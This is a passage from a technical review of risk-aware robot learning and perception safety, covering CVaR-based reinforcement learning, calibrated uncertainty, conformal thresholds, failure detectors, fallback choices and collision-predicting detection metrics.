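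The car's inputs were its own motion and the directions to the next two checkpoints, which it worked out with GPS. It had no camera, so the experiment shows that a robot can learn to be cautious about its speed and the terrain, but doesn't test whether it can learn to be cautious about what it sees. Stachowicz and Levine say that the method needs some actions known to be safe, such as driving slowly, and that it doesn't provide the guarantee a full-size self-driving car would need.

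### Copying a cautious teacher

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Toyota robot with an arm, a wheeled base and a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view. Learning directly from depth images failed, probably because drawing the images takes so much memory that few simulations can run at once. Groom and colleagues therefore trained a "teacher" policy in 4,096 parallel simulations, using an exact scan of the surrounding heights that only a simulator can provide. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions from depth images of 87 by 58 pixels.

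The teacher's critic predicts 200 quantiles of the return, which are values that divide the distribution into equal shares. Training then gives the bad outcomes more weight. The most successful version used the Wang transform, a formula from insurance pricing. If τ is a share of outcomes counted from the worst upwards, its new weight is

$$g(\tau) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \beta\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At β = 0, the worst tenth of outcomes has its normal weight of 10%. At β = 1 that weight rises to 39%, and at β = −1, a risk-seeking setting, it falls to 1%. CVaR at q = 0.1 would give the worst tenth all the weight and ignore everything else, whereas the Wang transform always keeps some weight on the better outcomes.

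Groom and colleagues tested the students on two tasks, with 800 trials per setting. In one, the robot had to reach a target among fixed obstacles and a cylinder that moved at random. In the other, it had to pick up a cube. Overall, the risk-aware students did about as well as the risk-neutral ones. But when the cube lay near the edge of the robot's reach, cautious settings gave better results in the worst 20% of trials, while risk-seeking settings had the higher average return. The risk-seeking robot grasped the cube sooner, which left more time to earn reward at the goal, but its grasp was sometimes poor.

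The students copied the teacher's caution, but they may not act cautiously when their own perception is uncertain. They learned by minimising the squared difference between their actions and the teacher's. Suppose a depth image could show either a low box or clear floor, with equal probability. The teacher knows which it is, and would stop for the box and drive at 1 m/s across the floor. The student's expected squared error is lowest at the average, 0.5 m/s, so it drives towards a possible box at half speed. A policy trained on the worst outcomes might stop. Groom and colleagues propose further training of the student on a risk-aware objective, which could correct this. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

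### Tail average or worst case

Han and Zhu argue against planning for the worst possible outcome, the strictest alternative to CVaR, when a planner samples a limited number of futures. Their planner, RCSP, samples possible movements of nearby obstacles, simulates each candidate velocity in all of these futures, and subtracts a multiple of the risk's CVaR from the average progress. Using the average risk instead could hide a rare collision, while using the worst sample would make the robot's action depend on a single unlikely future.

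For example, suppose a command leads to a collision in 0.5% of futures and the planner samples 100. The sample includes at least one collision 39% of the time. A worst-case planner would therefore reject the command at some moments and accept it at others, even though the danger is the same. With q = 0.1, the planner averages the ten worst samples, so a single collision adds only a tenth of its penalty.

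Han and Zhu's main experiments compared CVaR only with the average, and the difference was small. In 60 simulated trials in narrow passages with moving obstacles, CVaR scoring had no collisions and average scoring had one. Both used a safety filter, which forecasts the short-term result of each command and replaces any command that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. Without the filter, the CVaR planner collided in 47% of trials and ran out of time in another 35%. In these tests, the filter therefore mattered far more than the choice between CVaR and the average.

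In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) draw N possible next states for each action and assume that the worst of them will happen. Increasing N gradually shifts the method from the average case to the worst case. If a bad outcome has a 5% chance, the method treats its chance as 5% for N = 1, 9.75% for N = 2, 40% for N = 10 and 99% for N = 100.

They tried N = 1 and N = 2 on a simulated underwater robot that collects data and delivers it at transmission points. At each step, something may destroy the robot. Training allowed for a 5% risk of this by discounting future rewards, but never simulated the destruction itself. The table shows the average reward over 300 new environments:

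| Training | No destruction | 5% risk per step | 10% risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 (average) | 229.3 | 127.2 | 38.0 |
| N = 2 (mild caution) | 220.0 | 129.4 | 51.7 |

Caution reduced the average reward by 4% when nothing went wrong and raised it by 36% when the danger was twice what training had assumed. In Patel and Ruszczyński's example runs, the cautious robot delivered its data at the nearest transmission point instead of carrying a large load a long way.

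Patel and Ruszczyński explain the gain by noting that minimising a risk measure of this kind is mathematically equivalent to minimising the average cost under the worst model in a set of possible models of the world. For CVaR, the set contains every model in which no outcome is more than 1/q times as likely as the robot estimates. With q = 0.1, the robot is prepared for dangers up to ten times as likely as it estimates.

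Making q very small increases this margin, but it made the robot perform worse in several experiments. RACER drove fastest at around q = 0.1 (which Stachowicz and Levine write as α = 0.9), and its speed dropped sharply at q = 0.05 and below. A navigation policy that Groom and colleagues also trained on CVaR performed much worse once q fell below 0.05. The pendulum trained by Corso and colleagues did worse at q = 0.01 than at larger tail fractions. These results favour a moderate tail fraction, though the best value will depend on the task and on how well the robot can estimate the tail.

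### Changing the risk level during a run

A robot may need more caution in a school corridor than in an empty warehouse. In Groom and colleagues' system, the risk setting β is an input to the policy, so an operator or another program can change it without retraining. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) object in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* that most adjustable policies are trained on a narrow family of CVaR levels and rely on hand-tuned rules or sensor signals to choose among them. Their agent is trained with many different weightings of good and bad outcomes and, when deployed, plans for the worst of these weightings.

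The robot can also learn to set its own risk level. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, trained a policy that divides a fixed allowance of risk among the three nearest obstacles and also chooses how much extra distance to keep from each. A safety layer then makes the smallest change to the robot's command that satisfies a CVaR condition for each obstacle. In simulated crowds of 20 moving obstacles, the collision rates were:

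| Risk levels | Extra distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 14.4% |
| Learned | Fixed | 14.0% |
| Fixed | Learned | 7.6% |
| Learned | Learned | 2.6% |

Learning the risk levels hardly helped until the robot could also adjust its distance.

Avoiding collisions took more time in denser crowds. With 30 obstacles, the full system collided in 7.8% of trials, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary policy, but its successful trips averaged 16.3 seconds instead of 5.9. Part of that time difference may be because the ordinary policy completed mainly the easier trips. The effect on travel time with 20 obstacles is unclear, because the paper gives an average of 6.9 seconds in one table and 14.4 in another for what appears to be the same system. The robot also received the uncertainty of each obstacle's movement from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate it from its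 sensors.

### Too few bad runs to learn from

Methods that train a policy on its worst outcomes have few examples to learn from. The most direct method, called a CVaR policy gradient, runs the robot many times, discards all but the worst fraction q of runs, and adjusts the policy to do better in those. *Return Capping* (2025) attributes such methods' slow learning mainly to the discarded runs. At q = 0.05, the method keeps 50 of every 1,000 simulated runs. Kahn and colleagues' model car made about 200 short runs in each training session, so the same q would leave ten.

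Learning can also stop. Suppose an untrained robot crashes in 30% of its runs, and every crash has a return of −20. At q = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs are all crashes, so the CVaR is −20. If the robot finds a behaviour that cuts crashes to 20%, the CVaR is still −20, so training does not favour the new behaviour. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They prove that the chance of escaping it shrinks exponentially as the share of runs with the same bad return grows beyond q.

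One remedy is to start with q close to 1, so that the robot first learns from all its runs, and then gradually lower q. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) credits this to Greenberg and colleagues, who also generate dangerous situations more often than they normally occur. *Return Capping* keeps every run but limits the return a good run can contribute. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second training signal that also uses all the runs, and reports that its policies sometimes learned to avoid risk where other methods failed.

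A distributional critic avoids much of this waste because it learns from every step of every run, but the tail of its prediction still depends on rare events. Groom and colleagues' critic has 200 quantiles, and CVaR at q = 0.01 uses only the lowest two, so an error in either can change the policy. They suspect that such errors caused the breakdown at small q. They also could not train a CVaR policy for the cube task, although training with the Wang transform worked.

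### Dangers missing from the predicted distribution

CVaR can give more weight to a danger in the predicted distribution, but it can't add one that the distribution leaves out. At q = 0.1, the robot prepares for a collision with an estimated probability of 1% as if the probability could be as high as 10%, but an estimate of zero stays at zero. A critic trained without glass doors may predict a narrow range of good returns for driving through one, and the worst tenth of that range will look harmless. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has this limitation. It treats the critic's distribution as correct, so it accounts for chance but not for gaps in training.

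Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, replace the single distribution with a set of plausible ones, which is larger where there is less evidence. They estimate how many training examples resemble the new input and keep every distribution that explains those examples nearly as well as the best one does. If e similar examples were all harmless, a hazard probability p stays in the set as long as

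$$(1-p)^e \ge \alpha,$$

where α is a plausibility threshold that the developer chooses. With α = 0.05, ten harmless examples still allow a hazard probability of up to 26%, while 1,000 allow only 0.3%. With no similar examples, any probability is possible. The method then prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

Löhr and colleagues report that the method avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning tests, with little loss in average performance. However, it judges similarity by a trained network's internal features. If those features barely distinguish a glass door from an open doorway, the method will count thousands of open doorways as evidence that the way through a glass door is clear.

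RACER represents missing knowledge in another way, by pooling several critics. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) also uses several distributional critics for driving, but separates the two kinds of uncertainty by treating disagreement between critics as model uncertainty and the spread within each critic's prediction as the result of chance.

That spread can be misleading too. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) audited distributional critics trained on small versions of three video games. Prasad looked for moments when a critic predicted a trade-off in risk between its two best actions, so that a cautious player might choose differently from one who cared only about the average return. Prasad then restarted the game from each of these moments 2,000 times per action and compared the real returns with the predictions.

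For one common type of critic, between 66% and 84% of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the game, proved false when checked against real returns. None were confirmed in the 735 game states tested. The predicted trade-offs had almost no correlation with the real ones, and combining several critics did not solve the problem. When Prasad used the critics' CVaR estimates to choose actions at the moments with the strongest predictions, the results ranged from helpful to significantly worse than chance.

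The critics did much better in a game that Prasad designed to contain real gambles of known size. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs there, and the critic picked the safer action at least 99% of the time. Distributional critics can therefore learn about risk when it is real and visible in their inputs, but they may also predict differences in risk where none exist.

These findings don't contradict RACER's success, because a car on rough ground really does have to trade speed against the risk of rolling over. RACER's critics also had to judge speeds the car had not yet tried, where disagreement is more likely to reflect missing experience. Prasad's games may have offered few real trade-offs. Still, a robot that acts on a spurious difference between routes could give up a good route for one that is no safer. Prasad recommends checking uncertainty estimates against real outcomes at the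 decisions that depend on them, since a critic can fit the data well overall and still be wrong at those decisions.

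## Choosing when to stop, hand over or carry on

Even if an uncertainty score matches real outcomes well, developers have to decide how high it must be before the robot stops relying on its perception. They also have to choose a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or asking a person. Real hazards are rare, so most alarms will be false even with a good detector, and a fallback with dangers of its own can then cause more harm than it prevents.

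### Letting the model decline to answer

A model can make fewer errors if it is allowed to decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Suppose a perception model labels 1,000 objects and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If it abstains on the 200 objects it is least sure about, and they include 40 of the errors, it still answers 80% of cases and its error rate falls to 10/800, or 1.25%. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, those 200 objects would include only about ten errors, and the error rate would stay at about 5%. McAllister and colleagues measured the same trade-off for a whole robot by comparing the share of crashes averted with the share of time the robot drove itself.

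Chow (1970) showed in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* that a model should abstain when the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for any error and 0.1 for abstaining, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

A robot's errors have unequal costs, so the rule adds a third option to the cost-based threshold for braking. If p is the probability of a hazard and C_A the cost of the fallback, the robot should use the fallback when

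$$\min\big(p\,C_{miss},\ (1-p)\,C_{FA}\big) > C_A.$$

Suppose that missing a person carries a penalty of 1,000, a needless full stop 10, and slowing down for a closer look 1. If p is the probability that a person is present, the expected penalty is 1,000p for carrying on and 10(1 − p) for stopping. To minimise the expected penalty, the robot should carry on if p is below 0.1%, stop if it is above 90%, and slow down in between. Without the option of slowing down, it would have to stop whenever p exceeded about 1%.

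This calculation assumes that slowing down always prevents the collision. If slowing down fails one time in ten, its expected cost becomes 1 + 100p, and the robot should stop when p reaches about 8% instead of 90%. The right threshold therefore depends on both the perception model and how well the fallback works.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one camera image in 10,000 contains a hazard, and a detector catches 99% of hazards but also raises an alarm on 1% of harmless images. In a million images, it detects 99 of the 100 hazards and raises 9,999 false alarms, about 100 for every true one. At ten images per second, that is about one false alarm every ten seconds.

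Looking again can help a great deal. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by 99, the ratio of the two alarm rates, provided that errors in successive images are independent. With the costs above, and a fallback that always works, the robot's best action changes as the alarms accumulate:

| Alarms in a row | Chance of a real hazard | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.01% | Carry on |
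| 1 | 1% | Slow down |
| 2 | 49.5% | Slow down |
| 3 | 99% | Stop |

Tracking software also combines evidence across images, by following an object from one to the next. But errors are often not independent. A shadow shaped like a person may fool the detector in 20 successive images. If a real hazard also stays in view for 20 images, the million images contain five hazards and about 500 such shadows. Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove hardly any false alarms, and there would still be 100 of them for every true one.

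Waiting for a third consecutive alarm also takes time. At ten images per second, it comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its warning signals for robot arms worked well only with strong smoothing, in which each new reading counts for a tenth of the running score. This smoothing adds a delay, because the score takes seven updates to rise by half of a sudden jump in the readings.

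A monitor's alarms can look more reliable in testing than they will be in normal use if the test contains many more dangers. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether a car's planned path will end in a collision. In a simulated test where about half the cases were collisions, 95% of the monitor's alarms were correct when it was set to catch half of the collisions. On recordings of ordinary driving, where collisions were much rarer, only 46.5% to 63.1% of alarms were correct at the same detection rate, depending on the driving network. Some of that gap may come from differences between the simulation and the recordings.

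### Conformal calibration with 99 scenes

Chow's rule needs trustworthy probabilities, which perception models often don't provide. Conformal calibration can set a threshold without them, using only a score for how wrong the model was and a set of labelled situations that the model did not train on.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, apply it to a walking robot that must avoid chairs. The perception model draws a box around each chair, but the box may leave part of the chair uncovered. The score for a room is the margin by which the boxes must grow on every side to cover all the chairs. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled rooms and accepts a failure in 5% of new ones:

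1. Run the model in each room and record the margin that the room needs.
2. Sort the 99 margins from smallest to largest.
3. Add one to the number of rooms and multiply by the target success rate, which gives 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. Take the 95th smallest margin and enlarge every box by that much from then on.

The method works because a new room, ranked together with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The margin is too small only if the new room takes one of the last five places, which has a 5% probability. This holds however bad the perception model is, because a worse model gets a larger margin. But the developer needs at least 19 rooms for a 5% target. With 18 rooms, step 3 gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 margins.

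### What the 5% covers

The guarantee applies to the average over situations like those in the calibration set, not to each kind of situation separately. Suppose 90% of a delivery robot's scenes are in daylight, where its margin fails 1% of the time, and 10% are at night, where it fails 41% of the time. The average is 5%, so the guarantee holds despite the high failure rate at night. If the company then moves the robot to night deliveries only, the overall failure rate rises to 41%. Sinha and colleagues warn that keeping confidence measures accurate when conditions shift is generally hard.

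The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. About 1 in 40 calibration sets of 99 scenes would produce a margin that fails in more than 10% of new scenes. Dixit and colleagues reduce this risk by calibrating to a stricter target, so that the failure rate stays within the stated limit for 99% of possible calibration sets.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, point out that the guarantee limits the chance of each failure but allows one failure to make the next more likely. This matters little to a driver who faces one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but a company with a large fleet might see many vehicles fail at once. Luo, Zhao and colleagues found that failures were not highly correlated in two driving datasets.

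Using calibrated perception can itself cause a shift. Larger boxes around the furniture make the robot take different paths, so it sees the furniture from positions that the calibration may not have covered. Dixit and colleagues therefore set each room's margin to the one needed at the worst of many sampled positions, regardless of the path the robot takes.

### Chairs, drivers and a quadcopter

Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot in an 8 by 8 metre room with 30 different layouts of four to eight chairs. They aimed for safety in at least 85% of layouts, which required a margin of 0.73 metres. For comparison, they also calibrated the method on the average position instead of the worst one, which gave a margin of only 0.02 metres. The robot avoided collisions in 90% of layouts with the larger margin and in half with the smaller one.

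A margin of 0.73 metres on every side of every chair could easily block the room. The robot avoids this by combining its views as it moves, treating a spot as occupied only if the enlarged boxes cover it in every view so far. The calibration covers all the sampled positions at once, so in a room where the margin is large enough, the chair lies inside every box and stays marked as occupied. The empty space around it soon becomes available. In successful trials, the robot's paths were about as long as those of the less cautious version. In 100 simulated rooms, it had no collisions but reached its goal slightly less often than the alternatives. All the obstacles stood still, and the method would need changes to handle moving people.

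Luo and colleagues calibrate a warning system using only situations that became dangerous. They look at the safety score the system predicted for each one and set the threshold so that the system would have warned about nearly all of them. A 5% limit on missed dangers requires more than 19 dangerous examples, and they recommend about 30. With too few examples, the system has to warn almost all the time. They prove that a system that bases its warnings on the ranking of scores, with nine examples and a 5% limit, must raise an alarm in at least half of all safe situations. In their tests on recorded driving, the system stayed within its 5% limit with few false alarms, and in many of their driving and grasping setups fewer than 1% of safe situations set off an alarm.

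Unsafe examples are hard to collect, so it helps to use safe ones as well. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* describes a 2025 quadcopter warning system that learned from 25 unsafe flights and a varying number of safe ones. It raised fewer false alarms than versions calibrated on only the safe or only the unsafe flights. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

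### Failure detectors for robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), their success rates can reach 80% to 90% on tasks they were trained on but are only 30% to 60% on new ones. Developers therefore want a detector that stops the robot before it breaks something.

*SAFE* trains a small network to detect failures from the model's internal features, using both successful and failed runs. On a real robot arm, the researchers trained the network on ten tasks and tested it on those and three new ones. Given one failed and one successful run, the network scored the failed run higher 86.8% of the time on the familiar tasks and 64.2% on the new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They set the alarm threshold using successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed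 failures. On new tasks, however, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of five test settings.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a detection only if it comes no later than the failure, because an alarm after the robot has dropped a glass is of little use. They trained their detector on the part of each failed run before the mistake. Including the later part made early detection worse in most of their simulated tests, probably because the detector learned to recognize runs that had already failed instead of the signs that a failure was coming.

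They also compared two ways of setting the threshold. The simpler one limits only false alarms. The other accepts a threshold only if the calibration data show, with 90% confidence, that it meets targets for both false alarms and early detection. The table gives average results for simulated tasks, with an early-detection target of 35% in the last row:

| Threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | Early detections, familiar | False alarms, new tasks | Early detections, new |
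|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms limited to 20% | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| False alarms limited to 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Both targets, false alarms limited to 20% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |

On new tasks, the simpler method raised nearly twice as many false alarms as its 20% limit allowed. The stricter method stayed below 20% on average, but its rates were nearly the same as those of the simpler method with a 10% limit. All three rows use the same detector, so the stricter method had moved the operating point. Its practical advantage is that it can withhold a threshold, as it did in seven of the 14 experiments, so the last row covers only the other seven.

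Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate the share of alarms that are real. For the targets in the last row, the guaranteed share is 70.7%, but about 58% of the runs in their data were failures. The same formula gives only 1.7% for a robot that fails in one run in 100. On a real arm, their detector caught 47.6% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 25.8% on new ones, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. Random alarms would catch at most about 20%.

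Researchers disagree about whether a detector should learn from failures. Seligmann and colleagues argue that collecting failures is expensive and can be unsafe, so they train their detector only on successful examples. It uses two signals. The first measures how far the model's internal features are from those in training. The second compares successive plans. The robot plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the new plan should roughly match what remained of the old one. The detector raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold, which catches more kinds of failure than one signal would but can also cause more false alarms. If each signal has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can be up to 10%.

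*SAFE* objects that a robot meant for many tasks will constantly see unfamiliar things without failing. The results of Seligmann and colleagues suggest that a detector's performance depends heavily on the model it monitors. On three real tasks, with blocks, a drawer and cups, their detector scored between 0.86 and 0.93 with one vision-language-action model and between 0.63 and 0.81 with another. The score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. It tends to be higher when more runs fail, so it would probably be lower for a reliable robot.

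Methods also differ in whether the threshold changes during a run. *FailureSpot* (2026) follows *SAFE* in using a threshold that rises and falls with the scores of successful runs. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because some tasks vary greatly in length, so the same moment in two runs may belong to different stages of the task.

### Careful driving, braking and asking for help

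When a robot's perception is uncertain, it can switch to a simpler way of driving. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) let a neural network guide a robot in familiar surroundings and return it to a careful prior behaviour when the camera image looks new. An image counts as new if an autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. In familiar types of surroundings, the network let the robot drive 50% faster than the careful behaviour alone. In new ones, the robot lost this extra speed but could keep moving safely while it collected images. The network could then train on these images so that the robot could later drive faster there too.

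The careful behaviour does not rely on the network's predictions, so it can still work when they are wrong. The novelty check is the weak point. In tests by McAllister and colleagues, an image's unfamiliarity predicted crashes less well than chance. If Richter and Roy's robot treats a harmless new wall as novel, it only loses time, but if the autoencoder reconstructs a dangerous scene well, the robot keeps driving at full speed.

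Slowing down is often the least disruptive fallback. At half the speed, a robot gets twice as many images before it reaches an object and needs about a quarter of the braking distance. However, the extra images help little if the perception model makes the same mistake in all of them.

Stopping the car can prevent many collisions when the danger is real. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to a rule that stops the car when the predicted risk is high. In simulated emergencies, this cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7% without retraining the network. UniAD is the driving network that barely improved with Theocharous and colleagues' extra training. But the test included only emergencies, so it didn't measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

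A person can resolve cases that no automatic fallback handles well, but needs time to look at the scene, and the robot must do something safe while it waits. The company also needs enough helpers for the busiest hour. If 1,000 robots each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, about 17 people can keep up. If a power cut makes every robot ask every five minutes, the company needs 200. Requests for human confirmation piled up like this during a blackout in San Francisco.

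Ideally, the robot would choose a fallback to suit the problem, for example by retrying a missed grasp but stopping if it has picked up the wrong object. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also predicts the type of failure. On new tasks in simulation, its prediction at the first alarm was right between 20% and 26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. On the real arm, it was right 21.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These predictions are too unreliable for choosing between fallbacks when the wrong choice would be dangerous.

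### Why a fallback needs its own safety argument

Even a good detector can make a robot more dangerous if the robot's fallback is risky. In the earlier example of a million images with 100 hazards, a robot without a detector would have 100 collisions if every hazard caused one. With the detector, it misses one hazard and stops for the other 99. If five of those stops come too late, six collisions remain. But the robot also stops needlessly 9,999 times. If one needless stop in 1,000 causes a collision, for instance because a car hits the robot from behind, that adds about ten collisions, for a total of about 16. If one in 100 does, the total is about 106, which is more than without the detector.

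Stopping may be safe for a delivery robot on a wide pavement but not on a tram track, and a robot arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame creates a new danger. Developers therefore need evidence about the effects of a fallback such as stopping in the places where the robot will use it, both when the fallback is needed and when it starts without good reason.

The robot must also still be able to carry out its fallback when the alarm comes. Dixit and colleagues' planner checks this in advance by rejecting any movement that would leave the robot unable to avoid a collision. The check relies on the calibrated boxes to show which space is free, so a plan to stop can still fail if the boxes miss a chair where the robot intends to stop.

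*RiskWorld* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares alternatives with the original plan before switching. The system, designed for cars, considers 12 possible paths, two of which involve slowing down. It replaces the original path only if a traffic forecast shows added risk and another path is at least as safe on every risk measure and clearly safer on one. Otherwise, the car keeps its original path.

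This prevents some bad switches, but the system uses the same forecast to assess both paths, so a cyclist missing from the forecast would be missing from both assessments. Zeng and colleagues tested the system on recorded traffic and gave it the labelled positions of other road users, so the results don't show whether the fallback would be safe if the perception model missed someone.

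## Testing whether the robot became safer or only more timid

A robot trained for caution may collide less because it recognises hazards better, or only because it brakes more often, as it would with a lower braking threshold. The most direct test is to set the old and new systems to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many hazards each misses.

### The same number of false alarms

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) tested a monitor that uses one second of sensor and motion data to warn if it predicts trouble in the next five seconds. A simulated robot made 2,000 runs in a 20 by 20 metre arena with eight round obstacles. Ferzana weighted straying more than 3 metres from the direct route at 1, passing within 0.8 metres of an obstacle at 5, and hitting one at 25.

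"Fixed" weighting gave a training example with cost c a weight of 1 + 2c, so a near-miss counted 11 times as much as uneventful driving. "Adaptive" weighting also raised the weight when the robot was moving fast, was close to an obstacle or had unreliable sensor readings. The table shows results for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Severe events are those with a cost of 5 or more.

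| Method | Severe events caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.1% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary training, moved threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% |
| Fixed weighting | 98.5% | 33.3% |
| Adaptive weighting | 99.8% | 49.9% |

Each gain came with more false alarms. The monitor makes a prediction every 0.3 seconds, so a rate of 33.3% means about one false alarm per second of normal driving.

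Ferzana then compared fixed and adaptive weighting at the same false-alarm rate of about 33%, using thresholds chosen on separate runs. Adaptive weighting caught 98.6% of severe events and fixed weighting caught 98.4%. Ferzana acknowledges that nearly all of the adaptive version's earlier advantage came from raising more alarms.

The study has no such comparison between fixed weighting and ordinary training, and the table allows only a rough guess. The two rows for ordinary training fit a pair of bell curves whose peaks are 2.1 standard deviations apart. Those curves predict that ordinary training would catch about 95% of severe events at a false-alarm rate of 33.3%, while a straight line through the same two points predicts 98.6%. Depending on the estimate, fixed weighting may have cut missed severe events by two thirds or not at all.

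Across failures of all kinds, fixed weighting made the model slightly worse at telling danger from safety. When shown one moment before a failure and one before normal driving, the ordinary model scored the moment before the failure higher 94.3% of the time and the weighted model 93.4%.

Switching to XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, helped far more. With ordinary training, it caught 99.8% of severe events, and its precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%.

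### Runs that ended in collisions

None of the 2,000 runs included a collision, so all the severe events were near-misses. Ferzana therefore made 600 more runs with weaker obstacle avoidance, 108 of which ended in a collision:

| Method | Collisions caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 23.5% |
| Fixed weighting | 96.6% | 41.3% |
| Adaptive weighting | 98.4% | 79.9% |

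Ferzana considers the last row defensible only where a collision is catastrophic compared with an interruption. But adding random alarms to fixed weighting would have worked as well as adaptive weighting. If the monitor with fixed weighting also raised an alarm in a random 66% of the cases where it would otherwise have raised none, its false-alarm rate would rise to 79.9% and it would catch 98.8% of collisions, slightly more than adaptive weighting did. Fixed weighting itself does better than random alarms. Ordinary training with enough random alarms to reach a false-alarm rate of 41.3% would catch only 88.5% of collisions, compared with 96.6% for fixed weighting.

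This single-author study used a simple two-dimensional simulator. The monitor never controlled the robot, so the results don't show how many collisions its warnings would have prevented. Ferzana also used recordings from a real robot that follows walls. They contained no failures, so Ferzana used sharp right turns as substitutes for severe events. The recordings came from one continuous drive, which Ferzana cut into overlapping pieces and split at random, so nearly identical pieces could end up in both the training and the test data.

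### Scores meant to predict collisions

Testing a detector in a simulator takes much longer than scoring it on recorded data. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports three days for the simulator and about four minutes for the recorded data. Researchers have therefore looked for scores on recorded data that predict collisions.

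Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, propose that a predicted box should completely cover the real object as seen from the car. (The EC-IoU loss applies a similar idea during training.) Their score has two parts. The first is the share of the object's outline in the camera view that the predicted box covers. The second compares the true distances d to three points on the side facing the car with the predicted distances d̂:

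$$\mathrm{ADR} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3} \frac{d_i}{\max(\hat d_i,\ d_i)}\right)^{1/3}$$

Suppose the three points are 10, 11 and 12 metres away and the detector places each one a metre too far away. The product is 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 = 0.77, and its cube root is 0.92. If the box covers 90% of the outline, the score is 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.82. A box that is a metre too near and covers the whole outline scores 1.

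A detector could therefore get full marks by drawing every box somewhat too large and too near, which would make the car timid. NDS-USC reduces this problem by averaging the result with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed:

$$\text{NDS-USC} = \tfrac12\,(\text{NDS} + \text{mean USC score})$$

Liao and colleagues connected several detectors to a simulated emergency-braking system and compared their scores with their collision rates. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* reports correlations, ignoring the sign, of 0.925 for NDS-USC, 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mean average precision. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly linear relationship between score and collision rate.

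Plain average precision did much better in another experiment, in which Schreier and colleagues tested 16 detectors with a different planner in the CARLA simulator. Its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.903. The advantage of NDS-USC may therefore depend on the detectors and the planner.

Correlations calculated from so few models are also imprecise. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval is 0.63 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.925, and about 0 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.699. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 detectors, but these were eight designs, each saved at two stages of training, so they provided less evidence than 16 unrelated detectors would.

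A metric that correlates strongly with collisions can still favour timid cars, because a car that stops halfway has less opportunity to hit anything. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, the metric's correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with overall driving performance fell. They explain that the weighted score favours defensive cars, which complete less of the route.

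*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* assumes a correlation of 0.8 to estimate that roadside sensors at an intersection would cut collisions involving human-driven and automated vehicles from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. But the calculation attributes most of the random variation in yearly collision counts to differences in detection quality. The paper acknowledges that the estimate relies on strong assumptions.

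### Braking for phantoms and braking too late

A single score can hide whether a detector has become more timid, but the separate braking scores that Kaul and colleagues give to phantoms and missed hazards can reveal it. If a car approaches a phantom object at a relative speed Δv, from a distance R and with a reaction time t, the braking needed to avoid it is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)}.$$

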